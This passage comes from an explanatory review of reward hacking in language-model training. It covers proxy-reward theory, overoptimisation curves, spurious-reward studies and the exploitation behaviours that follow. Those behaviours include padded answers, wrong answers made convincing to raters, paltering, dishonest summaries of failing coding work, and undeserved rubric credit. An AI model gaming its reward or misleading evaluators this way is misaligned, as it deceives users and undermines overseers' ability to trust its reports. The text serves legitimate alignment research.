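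In all five, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty made the true reward much worse. Higher is better in every row:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
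| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The $\chi^2$ penalty in the table applies to how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, while the usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action. This matters in tasks with many steps, such as controlling diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in every action, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that writes one response has no such sequence of states, so for the language model the two penalties differ only in whether they use KL or $\chi^2$ divergence. Their results differ by 0.13, which is less than the variation between random seeds under the KL penalty.

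The table overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose each one's strength using the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy can't do. The developer would also have to estimate $r$. If the sample in the three-answer example contains no exploits, the estimate is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

### Training against the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same definition of a correlated proxy but asks which true reward would be worst for a given policy, among all those with correlation $r$ to the proxy. The policy then trains to do as well as possible in that worst case. If $g$ is the rise in the proxy, in standard deviations, the worst possible change in the true reward is

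$$r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

again in standard deviations. The new term is $g^2$. Part of the policy's movement went into raising the proxy itself, and that part cannot also have gone into exploiting the proxy's errors. The improvement on the earlier bound is modest. For best-of-16 sampling with $r = 0.9$, the guaranteed rise goes from 0.66 to 0.70.

In the three-answer example, this formula gives the actual change exactly, because only two true rewards on three kinds of answer fit the fixed mean, spread and correlation of 0.73. One is the reward in the example, which scores exploits at −1. The other scores the same rare answers at about 5.3, which makes them by far the best. Optimising the proxy therefore leads to very bad answers under the first reward and very good ones under the second, even though the starting correlation is the same.

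In the experiments, policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the $\chi^2$ penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case rewards are unsurprising, since the method optimises for them. A more useful finding is that the $\chi^2$ policies became more robust, with no change to the objective, when the separate network used to estimate $\chi^2$ was trained for longer. This network learns the ratio of new to old probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained it too little, so their policies still visited states that the base policy never reached.

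Nobody yet has a principled way to choose $r$, the assumed correlation. The study tested several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. If the real correlation is lower than $r$, the guarantee does not apply.

### Random errors and heavy tails

Exploits in the three-answer example do damage because they combine a high score with low quality. Purely random errors behave quite differently. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus a normally distributed error $\varepsilon$, and the two are independent among the base policy's responses. The reweighting factor then splits in two:

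$$e^{b\,r_P} = e^{b\,r_T} \times e^{b\,\varepsilon}$$

Because the error is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, and it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The policy therefore has the same distribution of true reward as if it had trained on the true reward with the same $b$. The mean true reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the true reward, which is never negative.

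Noise still makes the proxy rise more than the true reward. If the true reward is also normally distributed and its correlation with the proxy is 0.9, the true reward rises by $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the rise in the proxy. It does not fall, however large $b$ becomes. If the two rewards are jointly normal, reweighting shifts their averages but leaves their covariance unchanged, even when the error depends on quality. This is the one convenient case in which a positive correlation before training guarantees that the true reward rises with the proxy throughout the run.

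El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with independent normal errors, the correlation among the top-scoring responses shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this the benign case because the goal keeps rising. A falling correlation is therefore a reason to check the gold score, but it doesn't prove that quality has dropped, since it may only reflect the narrower range of scores among the selected responses.

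The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that in this case a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero and its true reward stays at its starting level.

Suppose the chance that a response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A response then scores above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. If a new policy writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A second policy that writes responses scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts also raises the average by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.0024. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation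 of 1, a 15-point rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5. The KL penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, which grows slowly even when the ratio is huge. The $\chi^2$ divergence is much larger, at about 100,000 for the first policy and 10 million for the second.

Kwa and colleagues also study selection by a score threshold. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the average true reward of the selected responses eventually returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a large error and carries no information about quality. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the candidates, where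 $\rho$ is the starting correlation. At $\rho = 0.99$, this is the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and $\rho = 0.99$, the correlation persists under their approximation until only about one candidate in 50 billion is selected.

In these results, independent errors do not push the true reward below its starting level, even if they are heavy-tailed. That happens only when errors are worse on bad responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the true reward is small. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^4$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.88 before training. Yet among roughly the top one in a million responses by proxy score, the average true reward is practically zero. A correlation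 mostly reflects ordinary responses, so it is weak evidence about responses this rare.

Dependence between the error and the true reward can do harm even when the errors have light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and the starting correlation is 0.52. Raising the score threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true reward of the selected responses from 0.74 to 0.34, because more of them are mediocre responses with a large positive error. As the threshold keeps rising, the average actually approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to pass. Either way, the average true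 reward stays limited, whereas with independent normal errors it would rise without limit.

Heavy tails do not seem to be the usual problem with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on random text, as did the larger model's on text written by a chat model. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Writing the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had nonetheless seen true reward fall, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors in reward models probably depend on quality, so that training for a high score also favours features people dislike. Both reward models are small and old by now, and no sample can rule out rare extreme scores. Rubric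 scores and unit tests have a fixed maximum, so they can't have heavy tails in this sense. They still aren't safe, as the three-answer example shows with a maximum score of only 3.

### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

The cleaning robot example helps explain why Skalse and colleagues found almost no unhackable proxies. The owner values the three rooms equally, but this time the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, not the kitchen. If the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, this proxy is unhackable. It may fail to reward an improvement, but it never reverses the true ranking.

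If the robot can act at random, the proxy can score a worse policy higher. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Language models also choose their words at random, so they too can give up a little of what the proxy counts for a lot of what it ignores.

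For a single prompt, therefore, only a correlation of exactly 1 rules out every policy change that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. At 0.99, some shift in probabilities still does both. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result even when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, are considered.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, such as a set of saved checkpoints. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem, which is that the policies must not all lie on a line when each is described by how often it takes each action in each state. Two policies, for instance, always lie on a line, and a proxy that scores them differently either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it. The theorem shows only that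 a suitable proxy exists, and finding it would require knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since training may never find the policies that a proxy misranks. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward but poses little risk. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict. That definition requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's.

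Laidlaw and colleagues chose the base policy as their threshold because a developer whose trained policy falls below it would have done better not to train. The definition therefore allows more exploitation when the base policy is worse. In the three-answer example at $b = 1$, exploits have risen from 1% to almost 10% of answers, the true reward is past its peak and the correlation is negative, but the definition does not count this as reward hacking.

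Judging each response separately avoids this. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as hacking if it earns the proxy reward but would fail with the loophole removed. When a prompt leaks the answer to a maths problem, for example, the researchers replace the leaked answer with a wrong one and check whether the model now gets the problem wrong. The test works only for known loopholes. Counting exploits also ignores how much harm each one does. At $b = 2$, exploits make up 49.5% of answers, just short of Deng and colleagues' definition of onset, but the true reward has already dropped from 0.48 to −0.05.

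## How do proxy reward and true quality change over a training run?

In a typical run, proxy reward and true quality rise together at first, then quality levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this pattern in 2022, and researchers have since found it with other models, graders and tasks. Quality can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. In 2025, a language model gained 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards.

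### An early curve from human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used PPO to train several policies against the same reward model but varied the strength of the KL penalty, so some policies moved much further from the base policy than others. Paid raters then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters.

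Light optimisation against a reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores correlated negatively with the raters' preferences. Each strength of optimisation was tested with a separately trained policy, so these results do not show how quality changes over a single run.

The researchers also used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, the automatic score for summaries. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with the raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had only imitated human examples. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed on 62%.

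### Formulas for the rise and fall

To fit formulas to such a curve, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold grader. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

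They measured the distance from the base policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With gold scores shifted so that the base policy averages 0, the best fits were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means a bigger gain at any distance, and a larger $\beta$ means overoptimisation starts sooner. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the base policy.

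Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. (One figure caption in the paper calls $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

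This example uses invented coefficients to show how the formulas behave. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gold score is already 0.99 with 16 responses, and by 60,000 it has fallen from the peak to 1.16. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the gold score peaks at 1.11 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55.

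After the peak, the best-of-n curve falls back to the base policy's level at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at $e$ times the peak distance. In the example, best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to fall back that far, so overoptimisation does it little harm in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

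Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then predicted gold scores well in a new experiment with up to 60,000 responses, a divergence of about 10, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from small distances to larger ones, but the researchers had already seen results for the whole range when they chose it. They found no satisfactory formula for proxy scores.

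The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold grader, which scored the pothole above the riddle's usual answer, is itself a larger reward model, so the curves measure agreement with people only indirectly.

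### What moves the peak?

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in $\beta$ shift the peak considerably. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.12 raises the peak from 1.11 to 1.88 and moves it from a KL divergence of 55 to 245.

More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

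Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are very small by current standards.

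At a given distance, a KL penalty raised PPO's proxy score but not the best gold score it could reach. The penalty slowed the policy's movement and eventually stopped it, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the formula to predict how much retraining the proxy during a run would help. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example, four stages would add about 1.5 to a peak of 1.11. However, retraining did not stop overoptimisation against Ye and Benton's score-only proxy.

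### Why can't KL divergence compare different methods?

In these experiments, PPO moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. KL divergence from the base policy grows only with the logarithm of $n$ in best-of-n sampling, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps under PPO without a penalty.

Much of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose the base policy begins its answers with any of 1,000 equally good openings, each equally often, and training leaves it using only one of them. The KL divergence is then $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, about the same as for choosing the best of 2,700 responses, but the answers are no better or worse. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal at a low KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking optimisation within one method, but it is a poor way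 to compare how strongly different methods have optimised the proxy.

Proxy score is a better common scale for comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

### Later tests of the curve

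Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation but left the policy with a much lower gold score. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a strong penalty can stop the policy well before the gold score peaks. Coste and colleagues got better results by training five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and using the lowest of the five scores as the reward. A penalty of 0.01 was then enough to prevent overoptimisation without notably lowering the gold score.

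The most detailed recent test concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, first derived a limit for responses whose gold scores are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The part with $K$ explains why gains at first grow in proportion to $d$. The other part reflects how much can be learned from the data. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normally distributed scores is at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average.

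The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses. These peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation instead of 99.2%. The experiment is convincing evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

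Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested best-of-n sampling and reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy. PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so developers can't apply their limit to PPO unchanged.

Researchers have found the same pattern with newer training methods. Aouad and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues, who found it with DPO and similar methods, and Ye and Benton found it in their story-writing policies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports it for GRPO on legal reasoning, where the decline came more from a switch to a different kind of output than from a loss of ability.

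### Curves with real accuracy

When problems have checkable answers, researchers can replace the gold reward model with actual correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and describe several outcomes:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Training reward rises, accuracy on new problems barely changes | Unit tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points |
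| Accuracy stalls while the reward rises | On logic puzzles, a rule-based checker's scores separated from true success at about step 250 |
| Accuracy falls while the reward rises | A model judge's rewards separated from true accuracy in mathematics at about step 450 |
| Accuracy collapses | With a model that scores reasoning steps as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K |

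Accuracy can also collapse when there is no answer key. In one study in the survey, the policy earned reward for matching its own most common answer, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, whatever the answers look like. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

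$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If $J$ is positive, training should still move the policy towards right answers. If $J$ is zero, the reward contains no information, and if it is negative, training should make the policy worse. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B learned from rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

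### Random rewards that raised accuracy

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found large gains from rewards decided by a coin flip, even though such a reward has a $J$ of exactly zero and a model should learn nothing from it. The paper used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
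|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base policy's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random, half the time) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct-answer rewards did clearly better than the random, wrong-answer and box rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse.

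Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. But more frequent code can explain only part of the improvement. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised overall accuracy to 57.6%, which accounts for about 8 of the 21 points gained.

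### How could a random reward have any effect?

A February 2026 revision of the paper attributes the gains to clipping, a feature of PPO and GRPO that stops single updates from changing the policy too much. Clipping compares the new probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its old one. Once the ratio of new to old goes outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, clipping ignores pushes that would move it further out but still allows pushes back towards the range.

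Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often, so clipping determines the net direction. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can hit both clipping limits, at 0.6 and 0.4. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and the net push is upwards. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If those tendencies lead to right answers, accuracy rises even though the reward contained no information about the answers.

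*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main habit was recalling the test itself. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500.

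The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. This supports the memorisation account but doesn't prove it. The new problems were long calculations with decimals, so habits other than memorisation that help on MATH-500 might not help on them. The correct reward also gave credit for close answers, while the random one was always 0 or 1.

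*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in the trained model's internal activity on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench. Accuracy on LiveMathBench still rose slightly, with gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same contamination pattern, but Llama and OLMo models did not.

Part of the apparent gain came from an unfairly low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the test wrapped each question in the official chat format. Without that format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well before reinforcement learning as after it. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers should credit training with better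 reasoning only if the trained model beats the base model under a good standard prompt.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that clipping makes a policy more confident, which helps some models and not others. Their tests mainly use MATH-500, so the results don't establish how much of Qwen's gain came from memory. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

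Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. There is less disagreement about whether the gains reflect real improvement. In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues write that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This also weakens other results, such as Qwen2.5-7B's improvement with 40% of its rewards reversed. That model is related to one Shao and colleagues tested and was scored on the same test, so some of its improvement may have had little to do with the rewards.

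### Which control runs would show that a proxy tracks the goal?

If proxy reward and accuracy rise together, the proxy may be guiding the policy towards better answers, or training may be raising both for separate reasons. For example, accuracy rose by 13.8 points during training on a reward for putting answers in a box, which was given whether or not they were right. Both cases produce a correlation across checkpoints, because any two quantities that rise throughout a run will correlate. To distinguish them, the developer has to compare the run with one that uses a less informative reward.

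Gupta and Joshi recommend several such comparisons. Together with the prompt test and a run on correct rewards, they cover the main alternatives:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random rewards, same settings | Gains from training itself |
| Rewards for format only | Gains from presenting answers as the test expects |
| Better prompts, no training | Gains from a low starting point |
| A second model family | Dependence on one model's habits |
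| Problems newer than the model | Gains from memorised tests |
| Correct rewards | The most that the set-up can deliver |

A random reward gives a baseline for measuring how much the proxy added:

$$\frac{\text{gain with proxy} - \text{gain with random reward}}{\text{gain with correct reward} - \text{gain with random reward}}$$

Shao and colleagues found that rewarding the most common answer produced 93% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. After subtracting the gain from random rewards from both, the figure is 74%. Rewarding only the presence of a boxed answer produced a smaller gain than random rewards.

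The same calculation gives 35% for rewarding a wrong answer, so a random baseline isn't enough by itself. The wrong answers in that experiment were ones the model often gave, and rewarding them may also have rewarded readable, complete solutions. Tests on new problems are the best protection, because the model can't recall the answers. On AIME 2025, most of the apparent benefit of the uninformative rewards disappeared.

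Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi describe training three models on self-generated rewards. Accuracy stayed level or rose, but together the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Comparing results problem by problem would reveal these losses.

Even if a proxy does well in all these comparisons, the results only cover training up to the last checkpoint tested, so a developer who trains further has to keep measuring true quality. The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments also improved at first, because the proxies had learned something about the gold grader's preferences.

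## What do models do when they exploit a reward?

A model exploits a reward by doing more of whatever easily raises the score, so its behaviour depends on what assigns the score. Policies trained against reward models and human raters have learned to write longer answers and to make wrong ones more convincing. Policies scored with rubrics mention more things or just claim to have met the criteria, while those scored with automatic tests find ways to pass without solving the problem.

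### Longer and more polished answers

Reward models often learn people's preference for longer answers, which look more thorough. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe how Singhal and colleagues traced this effect through training. Responses grew steadily longer, padded with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement from standard training.

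Newer kinds of reward have the same weakness. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In work by Zheng and colleagues that the survey cites, such models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. Policies rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning may also start to repeat themselves or correct themselves needlessly. DPO can also produce padded answers if training goes on long enough.

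A longer answer can be better, so to show exploitation, a study has to measure the quality of the answer's content separately from the reward score.

### Wrong answers that people believe

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. Some answers cited invented or selective evidence, and some programs were harder to read. The researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model. Raters with more time might have caught more of the errors, but developers who collect thousands of judgements also have to limit the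 time spent on each.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a model's responses. After training on feedback, the model received the top satisfaction rating on more than 80% of its responses, a 48% increase. Its responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

Recent models do much better on at least one test of this kind. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 includes a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5.

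### Credit that better graders would refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most detailed study of rubrics, separating a grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings identical. On the base policy's responses, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

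To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took every criterion for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed within 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. With the weak grader in medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the smaller policy.

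Random grading mistakes also produce new, undeserved credit, so a rate of 39% at the first measurement does not mean that the policy was already exploiting the grader that often. The rate can also rise simply because genuine improvement slows, leaving fewer deserved credits to count. The scores are stronger evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak grader, that grader's reward kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

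HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its published scores give 19%.) The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the explanations into three kinds. To illustrate these, suppose a criterion for the question about the sky requires the answer to say that air scatters blue light more than red, and that this also explains red sunsets.

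- In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted part of what the criterion required, such as the first half of this one.
- In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, as if a reader could work out the part about sunsets.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic, such as a remark that the atmosphere bends light.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total for both graders, and those shares hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered the same few kinds of mistake increasingly often, without finding new ones.

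### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults that the rubrics don't cover by comparing the base policy's responses to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three panel models judged each pair twice, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

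The two verdicts often conflicted on the same prompt. Among the 432 prompts where neither verdict was a tie, the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the base policy without it in 304 cases, or 70%. The ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Base policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
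| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics encouraged longer responses because criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

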